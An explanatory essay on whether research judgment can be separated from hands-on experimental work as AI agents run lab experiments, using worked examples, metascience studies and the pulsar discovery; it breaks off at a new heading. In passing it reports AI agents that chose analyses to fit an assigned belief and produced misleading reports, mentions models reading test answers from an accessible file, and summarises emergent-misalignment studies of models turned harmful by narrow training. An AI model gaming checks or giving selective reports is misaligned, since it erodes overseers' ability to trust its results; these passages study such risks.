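# Whether research judgment can be separated from hands-on experimental work

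## What is meant by research judgment, and by separating it from execution?

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to make good research decisions that have no obvious right answer. These include which problem to choose, which experiment to run next, whether a strange result matters, and when to give up on an approach. In AI research, the people who made these decisions usually did the hands-on work as well, or had done it for years before directing others. That link is weakening as AI agents take over much of the coding and many of the experiments at the leading laboratories. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. The laboratories say that people will keep making the decisions that require judgment.

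### The division of labour that laboratories describe

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. Anthropic uses "doing" to mean writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result, and says this takes "almost nothing in human time", though it still uses computing power. It says people keep an advantage, "for now", in taste and judgment: picking the problems worth solving, deciding whether to believe a result, and recognising when an approach will lead nowhere.

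OpenAI divides the work in nearly the same way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, while people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), expect that "deciding what is worth doing" will be a key long-term role for people.

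These claims differ in scope. Altman and Pachocki are talking about direction. Anthropic's list also includes trusting results. But when the company answers the objection that the human share of the work is the part that matters most, it describes that share as choosing problems, and it supposes that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. Deciding whether to trust a result is a different job, and it comes up every time an experiment finishes.

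The available measurements show more clearly who does the work than who judges it. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate). High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' text. That is weak evidence that people do the planning, since a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure is more informative because it shows that people were still steering projects after choosing them.

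Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, redirects it when needed and approves the output. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic applied this scale to its own records and put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put nothing at level 5. The person's remaining work at level 4 is almost all judgment, but the scale does not measure how well the person supervises.

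### One small experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model gets more school arithmetic right when it writes out its steps before answering. She takes 200 questions. The *baseline*, the method she compares the new one against, is the same model answering directly. The *metric*, the measure used to score each method, is the percentage of questions answered correctly. A short script picks the final number out of each reply and checks it. Some replies contain no final number, and the script skips them using a *filter*, a rule that decides which outputs count. The *run log* is the full record of the experiment, including the code, commands, every reply, and failed attempts.

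The baseline gets 140 of 200 right, or 70%. When the model writes out its steps, it gets 144 right, but 20 of its replies hit a length limit and break off before the answer. The script skips those 20 and divides 144 by 180, which gives 80%. The report reads: "Writing out steps raises accuracy from 70% to 80%."

If the script had counted the unfinished replies as wrong, the second score would have been 72%. A gain of four questions in 200 could easily come from chance, so the researcher might have called it a *null result*, an experiment that shows no detectable effect. If she had raised the length limit and rerun the test, the model might have finished all 20 replies correctly and scored 82%. The sentence in the report fits any of these cases.

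*Execution*, in this example, means writing the prompts and the script, preparing the questions, running the model, debugging, and producing the two percentages. *Strategic judgment* means choosing which problem or direction to pursue, such as whether written-out reasoning deserves a year of a team's time, and feedback on it takes months or years. *Tactical judgment* applies within a project, where feedback takes minutes to days. Asking why only 180 replies counted and deciding to raise the limit are both tactical. The rule for skipping replies was also a tactical decision, but whoever wrote the script may have made it in passing, to stop the program from crashing. If an agent wrote the script, perhaps no person made the decision.

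The boundary between judgment and execution is hard to draw on a task list. Even Epoch AI's "run" phase requires judgment, because it includes watching training runs and catching problems as they emerge, and someone has to decide what counts as a problem. Epoch AI's researchers split the tasks that call for taste more finely than the rest because people disagree about them.

The two kinds of judgment also depend on each other. A director who abandons written-out reasoning because three experiments found no effect has made a strategic decision. If a length limit caused all three null results, the decision was bad, however well she understands the field.

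Anthropic tested models' tactical judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work before that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the figures do not show that the model judges better than researchers in general. They do give a reason to take "for now" seriously. Whether people will keep their own judgment is a separate question, since they could lose it even if models never become good at it.

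### What separation can mean

The person least involved in running an experiment sets the rules beforehand and leaves. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a loop in which an agent runs one experiment after another. Fortune (2026) described its stopping criterion, which fixes how long each loop runs and when the agent should stop and report. The person who writes such a rule exercises judgment about stopping only once, before seeing any results. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a long-established family of methods for automatically finding good data, model designs and settings. AutoML systems tend to use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try, whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. The agent therefore makes some of the judgments about what to try next.

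A person who reads the finished report is somewhat closer to the experimental work, and one who opens the run log is closer still. The researcher in the arithmetic example could find the 20 broken replies in the log without writing any code. Whether that counts as separation depends partly on how the term is defined. She has not executed anything, but she has looked at the data, and she has to know what a broken reply looks like. In their statements, the laboratories do not specify which of these distances they mean.

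The question whether judgment can be separated from execution is also three questions:

- Exercise: can a person judge well today from reports of work that someone else ran?
- Acquisition: can a person become a good judge without having run experiments?
- Maintenance: does a good judge stay good after she stops running them?

Exercising judgment, acquiring it and keeping it current can depend on hands-on work to different degrees. Suppose the researcher has run tests like this for ten years. When an agent runs the next one, she reads its one-line report and immediately asks how many replies the script skipped, because she once lost a week to unfinished replies. She can exercise judgment from a report. Her colleague joined last month and has only ever read agents' reports, so he does not think to ask. He may pick up the judgment from her, which would be acquiring it without hands-on work,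 or he may learn to repeat the question without knowing what to do with the agent's answer. Five years later, she still asks about unfinished replies, but models no longer fail that way. They now find the correct answers in a file that the test left accessible. She has never seen that happen, so her judgment, though once good, is out of date.

If researchers can exercise judgment without hands-on work but cannot acquire or maintain it that way, a laboratory could do well for years and then run short of people with good judgment. If only maintenance requires hands-on work, the remedy might be as simple as sending senior people back to the code from time to time. Testing each possibility also requires different evidence. Exercise can be tested now by giving experienced researchers reports with known faults. Testing acquisition requires people who trained without hands-on work, and few of them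 exist yet. Testing maintenance requires measuring the same people twice, some years apart.

Most of what the laboratories say concerns the exercise of judgment by people who learned by doing. Anthropic describes a normal career there as a ladder. New staff carry out tasks that someone else specified, later they design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Agents are taking over the specified tasks first. One employee quoted by the company had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic selected these anonymous remarks, so we can't tell from them how common either experience is, but the second describes someone failing to exercise a skill they presumably still have.

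### The factory precedent

Factory managers and their critics argued over a similar division long before computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, proposed in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that managers should gather the know-how of skilled workers, turn it into rules, and plan each task in advance, so that workers would follow written instructions. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, attacked this in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) as the separation of conception from execution. He accepted that one person can carry out what another has conceived, but objected that the arrangement drained skill from the workers and gave managers a monopoly of knowledge with which to control them. Taylor's machinists lost the planning, whereas a researcher who directs AI agents gives up the execution. Taylor had trained as a patternmaker and machinist, and his method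 required planners to study the work closely before they planned it. The precedent therefore supports the idea that planning can move away from the shop floor, but gives much weaker support to the idea that planners will go on planning well once none of them has handled the machines.

### Orchestration, or judgment inside the work

Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, speaks for the optimistic view in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). She expects research to move "from hands-on execution to high-level orchestration": scientists will start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, then adjust the direction. She grants that agents are not fully reliable yet. One obstacle is tacit knowledge, the knowledge that people use in practice but have not written down, or cannot. Models lack much of the craft that gets a cell line to grow or a simulation to run well.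 Google DeepMind's partial answer is "skills", often plain text files that tell an agent how to perform a task and what to produce, and Latysheva has put parts of her own research process into such files. (She could write them because she had done the work.)

Strategic judgment is slow to develop because a researcher completes so few projects. Someone who directs many agents sees more outcomes in a year than someone who runs each experiment by hand, so they might develop this judgment faster.

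In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory holds that experimental work contains judgment that "cannot be separated cleanly from execution". Scientists have to judge, for example, whether an instrument is working properly, whether a specimen is typical of its kind, whether an anomaly (an unexpected result) is worth pursuing, and whether a measurement bears on their question. He has physical experiments in mind, but his examples also apply to the arithmetic test, where the script is the instrument, the 200 questions are the specimen, and the count of 180 is the anomaly. Someone still has to decide whether school arithmetic reveals anything about reasoning.

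His conclusion is milder than that phrase suggests. He writes that automation can change who or what operates the apparatus, but that science will still need people who understand the experiment and how it fails. A person might gain that understanding without operating anything. DeBardeleben also raises an objection to his wider argument: selecting and validating ideas both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them take less effort too. Part of his reply is that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. This is a weaker reply in machine learning, where an agent can often make the missing measurement itself, for instance by raising the length limit and running the test again. Something would still have to prompt the agent to do so, either its own checks or a person's request.

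The two sides disagree less about how judgment is acquired. DeBardeleben thinks that repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data gives researchers the background to recognise an odd result as surprising. In the article that quotes Latysheva, Google DeepMind warns that agents could de-skill new scientists before they develop the judgment to use agents well, and suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without them. For maintaining judgment, DeBardeleben points to Richard Mitchell's proposal, which draws on aviation and nuclear control, that organisations add "manual gates" to automated work, where people do the task themselves to stay in practice.

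The sharper dispute is over whether someone can exercise research judgment without doing the experiments, and part of it can be tested. An orchestrator who reads the morning's reports can judge them well only if the facts that should change her mind, such as the 20 unfinished replies, are in the reports or she thinks to ask about them.

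## Which decisions in the running of an experiment change its conclusion?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less harmful. Somebody has to choose the test prompts, the baseline, the filter and the metric. They also have to set the *tuning budget*, the number of settings tried for each method. A new method tried with fifty settings will often beat a baseline tried with one, even if the two are equally good. They also choose the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random choices. The same code with another seed gives somewhat different answers and scores. Finally, they have to decide when to stop, including how long to train, how many prompts to test, and whether to run the test again after a disappointing result.

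A report of an experiment usually gives the method, the comparison and the score. Researchers leave out most of the other choices because they seem routine, and seldom because they want to hide them. They often copy these choices from the previous experiment, and they have no results to report for options they didn't try.

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called the flexibility researchers have in collecting and analysing data *researcher degrees of freedom*, and argued that researchers who do not disclose it can present almost anything as statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a treatment does nothing and a researcher analyses the data in ten ways. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one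 would be significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but still above 5%.

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013) pointed out that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if she chose it after seeing the data and would have chosen another had the data come out differently. They called this the *garden of forking paths*. In the arithmetic test described earlier, a researcher might look for broken replies and drop them if the score is low, but not look if it is high, and she could defend her single analysis in either case.

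### One experiment, three results

The laboratory's question about harm can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The untreated model and the treated model each answer 1,000 prompts. Someone labels every answer as harmful or harmless, and as coherent or incoherent.

| | Untreated model | Treated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 120 | 90 |
| Incoherent answers | 100 | 400 |
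| Incoherent and harmful | 60 | 30 |
| Coherent answers | 900 | 600 |
| Coherent and harmful | 60 | 60 |

If the researcher counts all 1,000 answers from each model, the rate of harmful answers falls from 12% to 9% with the treatment. If she drops the incoherent answers, the rate rises from 6.7% (60 of 900) to 10% (60 of 600). If she counts only answers that are both coherent and harmful but still divides by all 1,000, the rate is 6% for both models, and the treatment appears to have no effect.

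The arithmetic is right in all three cases. Statistical significance doesn't settle the matter either, because both the fall (p is about 0.03) and the rise (p is about 0.02) are significant by a standard test for comparing two proportions, treating the answers as independent.

A director who wants to know which figure to believe first needs to see the table, because none of the three percentages includes its most important row, the number of incoherent answers. The treatment quadrupled that number, to 400 in 1,000. If she is deciding whether to release the model, that is probably reason enough not to.

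If she wants to know about harm, she has to read some of the incoherent answers to find out why 60 of the untreated model's 100 are labeled "harmful", against 30 of the treated model's 400. The untreated model may ramble but still give usable instructions for making a poison. If so, those answers should be counted, and a filter that drops them removes half of that model's harmful output. Or the answers may be nonsense that happens to contain alarming words, in which case the labels are wrong and the 12% is too high. Reading thirty answers from each model might be enough to tell.

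She also needs to know which prompts produced the incoherent answers. If the treated model breaks down mainly on harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, the filter removes harmless answers and the harmful ones make up a larger share of what is left. The rate then rises to 10% although the model behaves no worse on the dangerous prompts. The table would look the same if the model broke down on prompts that used to get harmful answers and started giving harmful answers to other prompts. If both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, she can compare them on the prompts that both answered coherently, of which there must be between 500 and 600. That comparison comes closest to showing whether the treatment changed the model's behaviour on prompts it still answers coherently, but it doesn't cover the prompts where the model breaks down.

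An agent could give the director all of this, but she would have to think to ask for it, as with the 20 unfinished replies in the arithmetic test. A report that "harm fell from 12% to 9%" gives her no hint that incoherence was an issue, whereas "among coherent answers, harm rose from 6.7% to 10%" does.

### The rule behind a misalignment rate

Published research on AI safety uses a filter of this kind. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. They measured it using a second language model as a judge. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Nadaf (2026) describes and reuses this rule in *Emergent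 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The coherence cut-off is there because a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that refusals can score low too.

The filter has a good purpose, but it can mislead. In one experiment, Nadaf took a model with no bad training and added a direction to its internal activations, at increasing strength, to push it towards misalignment. At the highest strength in the planned range, 98.1% of the answers were coherent and the misalignment rate was 45.4%. One step above that, the model's language collapsed and the misalignment rate fell to 5.4%. Only 4.7% of its answers were still coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. Someone who saw only the two misalignment rates would think the model had recovered.

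An answer must be coherent to count toward the 5.4% rate, yet only 4.7% of answers were coherent. Nadaf usually averages the rate prompt by prompt and leaves out answers close to the subject of the bad training. This could explain the discrepancy, but the table doesn't give the counts needed to check. Elsewhere, Nadaf scored one set of 700 answers at 45.4%, 50.4% and 58.3%, depending on how the answers were averaged and whether the near-subject ones were included.

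Researchers who use the same cut-offs sometimes calculate misalignment rates with different denominators. Nadaf divides by all the answers, while *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, divides by only the coherent ones. In one of its experiments, a model trained on harmless aesthetic preferences produced 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 misaligned. The misalignment rate is 5.88% if divided by the coherent answers and 4.5% if divided by all of them. The gap is small here because most of the answers were coherent, but comparing rates from two papers could still mislead if nobody checks which denominator each used.

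The exact cut-off also mattered. In 2,100 scored answers that Nadaf examined, the judge gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. The two most common, 20 and 30, made up more than four-fifths of the answers, so changing "below 30" to "30 or below" would move a large block of answers across the cut-off. A check before scoring started also caught a fault in how Nadaf's code would have read the scores. One common method would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8, so every answer would have failed the coherence test without raising an error.

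The choice of questions can also change an experiment's conclusion. According to Nadaf, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The difference was even larger in a later study, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), in which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4%, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. When the researchers told the model to write its answer inside a code template, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. A director who read only the "below 0.4%" result would misunderstand how the model behaves, even though the figure is correct.

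Nadaf's work calls for some caution. It is a preprint by one independent author about one mid-sized model, and Nadaf says that fewer than half of the 3,829 values in its numerical record have ever been checked. But the lesson about denominators doesn't depend on whether the preprint's theory of misalignment is right.

### Baselines, seeds and answer lengths

Besides deciding what to count, researchers must decide what to compare the count with, and there is good evidence that their choices of comparison have misled them.

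In 2025 many groups reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, had made small models better at mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested a number of these models under the same conditions. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The researchers ran nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed, and scores on the small tests varied by 5 to 15 points. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words also changed scores. So did the limit on answer length, which spoiled the arithmetic test described earlier. Lower limits cut answers off and reduced scores, and published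 evaluations had used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (pieces of words).

The three Open-RS models show how this can change a conclusion. They were built from a small DeepSeek model, with reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the starting model and the new ones over ten seeds each on AIME'24. The starting model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of them differed significantly from the starting model. Some other reported gains held up. DeepScaleR reached 37.0% and improved on the other tests as well, and models that learned from written-out solutions did consistently better than their baselines. So it would be wrong to dismiss the whole literature, but someone reading the original papers could not have told from the size of the claimed gains that DeepScaleR's would hold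 up and Open-RS's would not.

A director who chose the next year's direction by the largest reported gains could therefore be relying on gains that came from one lucky random seed or a badly run baseline.

The baseline itself can be too weak, and researchers may not feel like doing the work to improve it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a popular tool for interpreting language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for something a person can understand. The researchers tested whether these features help with the practical task of training a *probe*, a small classifier that detects some property of a text (such as whether it is about basketball) from the model's internal activity.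 They compared probes built on the features with ordinary probes built without them, on 113 datasets.

At first the comparison used only the activity at the last token of each text, and the sparse autoencoder won on 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers, which pooled information from every token, had found a slight advantage for the method. So Kantamneni and colleagues pooled too, on 60 of the datasets, and the sparse autoencoder's win rate rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers gave them a good way to pool as well, the win rate dropped to 8.7%. If the researchers had stopped at 19.6%, they could have truthfully reported that pooling made sparse autoencoders almost nine times as likely to win.

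The researchers nearly drew a wrong conclusion themselves. One sparse autoencoder feature appeared to reveal that a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. This looked like a success for sparse autoencoders until the researchers found that a simple probe could identify the errors too. They advise putting as much effort into the baseline as into the new method. They also admit that more work on the sparse autoencoders might have changed the result. A report should therefore include how much tuning each method received, since whether one method beats another depends partly on the effort put into each.

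An unnoticed difference in the data can also change an experiment's conclusion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment. In one version of the experiment, the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed, suggesting that a little safe training gave lasting protection. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A reader who saw only a summary such as "we trained on safe answers to the same questions" would have had no reason to ask about length.

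### Many analysts, one dataset

Many-analysts studies test whether cases like these are all due to mistakes that better researchers would avoid. The organisers give several independent teams the same data and question, then compare their answers.

In the best-known example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams work on the same question about immigration and social policy, and their estimates also varied widely. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found variation among teams analysing a single set of brain scans, which go through many processing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues attribute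 the disagreements in such studies to an accumulation of reasonable decisions, not to error or lack of expertise.

These studies take months or years to organise. AI agents make them much easier to run, and Bertran and colleagues ran one with 4,946 automated analyses, using four language models and three datasets, including the football data. They fixed the quantity to estimate so that the results would be comparable, but let the agents choose how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for and which statistical method to use. Another AI system read the full record of each analysis and rejected those with serious faults, which left 3,303, or 67%.

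The accepted analyses still disagreed, even about whether the effect was positive or negative on a question about television news and political views. The researchers traced the differences to particular choices, such as how many variables to adjust for and whether to combine several election years. They also varied the agents' attitudes by telling some that the hypothesis was implausible, telling others that it was plausible, and instructing others to look for supporting evidence. The share of agents who declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical agents and those most strongly instructed to find support.

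Agents may disagree even when given the same instructions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed between repeated runs with identical settings, though it tested one task on one dataset and did not let the models revise their code.

For a director who reads reports, the most troubling evidence comes from Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs, such as that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models and saw the results before planning the next ten. It then chose one of the hundred models to report. Across four topics, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results from the same data. This happened even when the researchers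 shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

Miao and colleagues then asked reviewers whether the reports contained any major methodological error. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, or 86%. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of the reports, three people to each, and a majority passed 31. (The human reviewers did not agree very well, so their figure is rough.) The reviewers had a summary of each analysis about as detailed as a published paper would give, including the variables, the exclusions and the statistical model. This is a worse problem than missing details, because the summary listed the choices behind the reported number but gave no sign of the other 99 analyses or why the agent had passed over them. An agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to produce all 100 analyses.

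The two AI studies differ on how much belief alone affects an agent's results. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between agents told that the hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible. The large differences came from instructions to search for support. In the study by Miao and colleagues, belief was enough without such instructions. One likely reason is that their design required every agent to try a hundred analyses and pick one, so every agent was already searching. If so, an agent that runs one analysis on a neutral question may be fairly safe, and the danger grows with the number of attempts, which an agent can make with very little effort.

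A more complete reporting form could solve this to some extent. Bertran and colleagues took the written specification of one human team from the football study and had agents repeat the analysis, departing from the specification where they saw a reason to. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so in that case the written account had captured the decisions that mattered. However, *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions under a fixed list of headings, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit, and at least one decision missing from the list changed a conclusion. A form can only cover choices that somebody has already thought of, so it would have a box for exclusions but probably not for the length of the safe answers.

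### Why physicists hide the result from themselves

The evidence so far favours getting closer to the data, but physicists take one opposing argument seriously enough to have built procedures around it. A researcher who can see how each choice changes the answer may keep adjusting until the answer looks right, and then stop. Even an honest researcher can do this if she checks surprising results more carefully than expected ones.

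Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter argued in 2015 for *blind analysis*, a method physicists use to keep an analyst's hopes from biasing the result. In one version, a colleague or a program adds a secret number to the measurements. The analyst can still search for faults and decide what to exclude, but she can't tell which decisions bring the answer closer to the one she hopes for. Once she has settled the analysis, she removes the number and reports the result, whatever it is.

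The harm experiment could work in a similar way. A colleague mixes all 2,000 answers together and removes the labels that show which model wrote them. The researcher reads a sample, decides whether alarming word salad counts as harmful, and chooses a rule for incoherent answers. Then she gets the labels back. She can't have chosen the rule because it favoured her method, since she didn't know which rule would. The drawback is that she learns only at the end that 400 of the 500 incoherent answers came from one model. If she then wants to run a different analysis, she can, but she should say that she thought of it after seeing the result.

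The study by Miao and colleagues gives some support to the physicists' worry. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. Their results diverged over the following rounds, as they saw how each analysis had come out and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which one to report. In one case, two agents found nearly the same small negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding. The other attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them. That adjustment is respectable, so it's hard to object to afterwards.

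But blind analysis does not show that researchers can exercise judgment without seeing the data, because a blinded physicist examines the data in detail and only the result is hidden. A director who reads an agent's summary instead of the data knows the result, which can bias her decisions, but lacks the detail she needs to make them well.

The case for having people set the rules before an agent begins is stronger. Nadaf set one such rule in advance, under which the main experiment would go ahead only if a model already known to be misaligned reached a rate of 15% under the judge. For physics laboratories, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, recommend freezing the key metrics so that an agent can't exploit them. They also recommend that separate agents, preferably using a different language model, check each result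 without seeing the first agent's reasoning. In the harm experiment, a checking agent given the question and the answers but not the first agent's filter might choose a different filter and so reveal the disagreement. Reed and colleagues describe six projects that produced useful work under their framework, but they have not yet measured how much the framework contributes.

Rules fixed in advance also depend on what their author knew at the time. To write a rule about incoherent answers, she has to know that a treatment can make a model incoherent. When the rule misses something, someone has to be free to reopen the analysis. Rao and colleagues discovered the difference in answer lengths when they returned to the training data after getting their result. If they had fixed the analysis beforehand and refused to reopen it, they would have reported that 40 good examples could cure a misaligned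 model.

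## What does it take to notice an unexpected result?

Rao and colleagues reopened their analysis because they noticed that the safe answers were longer than the risky ones. A researcher who never notices such a thing has nothing to reopen. The difference in length was an anomaly, and several things have to happen before an anomaly can change anyone's mind:

- It occurs. Some experiments never create the conditions for it.
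- Somebody, or some instrument, records it.
- The person judging the experiment sees it, which means that it survives every filter, average and summary between the raw record and the page she reads.
- It conflicts with something she expects.
- She thinks it is worth pursuing, and doesn't put it down to chance or a bug.

The probability that she pursues the anomaly is the product of the five probabilities:

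P(pursues) = P(occurs) × P(recorded) × P(seen) × P(conflicts) × P(worth pursuing)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. P(seen), for instance, is the chance that she sees an anomaly, given that it occurred and is in the record. The formula therefore follows from the ordinary rules of probability, even if the steps are not independent.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has an agent train a model to give shorter answers to medical questions. The agent then asks the model 1,000 questions and writes a summary with the average length and accuracy of the answers. As a side effect of the training, 20 of the answers tell the patient to stop taking a medicine. One researcher reads 100 of the answers, picked at random. Another, equally experienced, reads only the summary.

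The figures below are invented, except for 0.88, which is the calculated chance that 100 answers drawn at random from the 1,000 include at least one of the 20.

| Step | Reads 100 raw answers | Reads the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The side effect occurs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The agent saves the full answers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The researcher sees it | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| It conflicts with what she expects | 0.60 | 0.80 |
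| She thinks it worth pursuing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.075 | 0.011 |

The summary reader has the higher figure for conflict because an agent that mentions the medicine advice at all has already singled it out, whereas someone skimming a hundred answers may read past it. Overall, though, the summary reader has only a 1.1% chance of pursuing the side effect, compared with 7.5% for the researcher who reads the answers.

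Reading the answers takes time, though. If the summary reader gets through ten similar experiments while her colleague reads one set of answers, she will pursue an average of 0.11 side effects, compared with her colleague's 0.075. Someone who directs many agents could therefore find more anomalies in total while missing nearly all the anomalies in any one experiment. That might suit a laboratory looking for new research ideas, but it would not suit one deciding whether to release this model to patients.

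Multiplying the chances also shows where an improvement would help. If the agent had to attach the strangest answers to its summary, and this raised the summary reader's chance of seeing the problem from 0.10 to 0.50, her overall chance would rise to 5.7%, not far below her colleague's. But a newcomer who reads the 100 raw answers may not know what the model said before training. If that leaves him only a 0.10 chance of recognising the medicine advice as odd, his overall chance is about 1.3%, hardly better than the experienced researcher's with only the summary.

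### A quarter of an inch in 400 feet of paper

Jocelyn Bell Burnell found the first pulsar in 1967 while reading raw output from a radio telescope. (A pulsar is the spinning remnant of a star, from which regular pulses of radio waves reach the Earth.) She was a PhD student at Cambridge, and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed the telescope to pick out quasars, which are distant, compact sources whose signals flicker as they pass through the solar wind. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) recalls that she helped to build the telescope, then had sole responsibility for operating it and analysing the data. Its pen recorders produced 96 feet of chart paper a day, and she read it all by hand. The team had decided not to use a computer at first because they wanted to get to know the telescope's behaviour and thought a person could recognise different kinds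 of signal that would be hard to describe in a program.

After a few hundred feet of chart paper, Bell Burnell could tell the flickering sources from radio interference. Six or eight weeks into the survey, she noticed some "scruff" that looked like neither, and realised she had seen it before from the same patch of sky. In slides for a later talk, she gives its size as about a quarter of an inch in the 400 feet of paper that covered one scan of the sky, or one part in about 19,000. An average over the whole chart would have hidden it. A program that sorted every signal into "flickering source" or "interference" would have put it in one of those classes.

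The chart ran too slowly to show what the anomaly was, so she went to the observatory each day to make faster recordings when the source passed overhead. For weeks she recorded only receiver noise. She skipped one day to go to a lecture, and the anomaly appeared on that day's ordinary chart. At the end of November she recorded it at high speed as a series of pulses one and a third seconds apart.

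Hewish's first reaction was that the pulses must be man-made, which Bell Burnell calls a very sensible response. She attributed her own openness to ignorance, since she didn't see why they could not come from a star. But Hewish came to the observatory the next day, saw the pulses, and then went back through the recordings. He established that the source kept sidereal time, returning with the stars about four minutes earlier each day. Other astronomers keep that schedule, but almost nothing else on Earth does. Two colleagues detected the pulses with a different telescope, which ruled out a fault in the first, and another colleague showed that the source lay well outside the solar system.

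Bell Burnell noticed the signal because she knew how this telescope's charts normally looked. Once she had shown it to others, people who had not been reading the charts did much of the interpretation, and did it well. Hewish knew more astrophysics than she did, but that was no substitute for her familiarity with the charts, and if anything it made him more doubtful.

While Bell Burnell was away at Christmas, Hewish kept the survey running. He changed the paper, filled the ink wells, and piled the charts on her desk without analysing them. Soon after she came back, she saw two more patches of scruff on a single piece of chart. Keeping the telescope running was execution, which someone else could do for her, and reading its output was a separate job. A researcher today could likewise leave all the execution to an agent and still read the output, although Bell Burnell had learned what normal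 output looked like by reading a lot of it when nothing unusual was happening.

One discovery can't show how many anomalies people miss. Bell Burnell went back through several miles of her own charts looking for scruff she had overlooked, and found a few faint candidates but nothing as definite as her first four sources. That suggests she was good at spotting anomalies, though she was checking her own work. She also warns that she told the story eight or nine years later and had some difficulty remembering it accurately.

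### How biologists handle surprises
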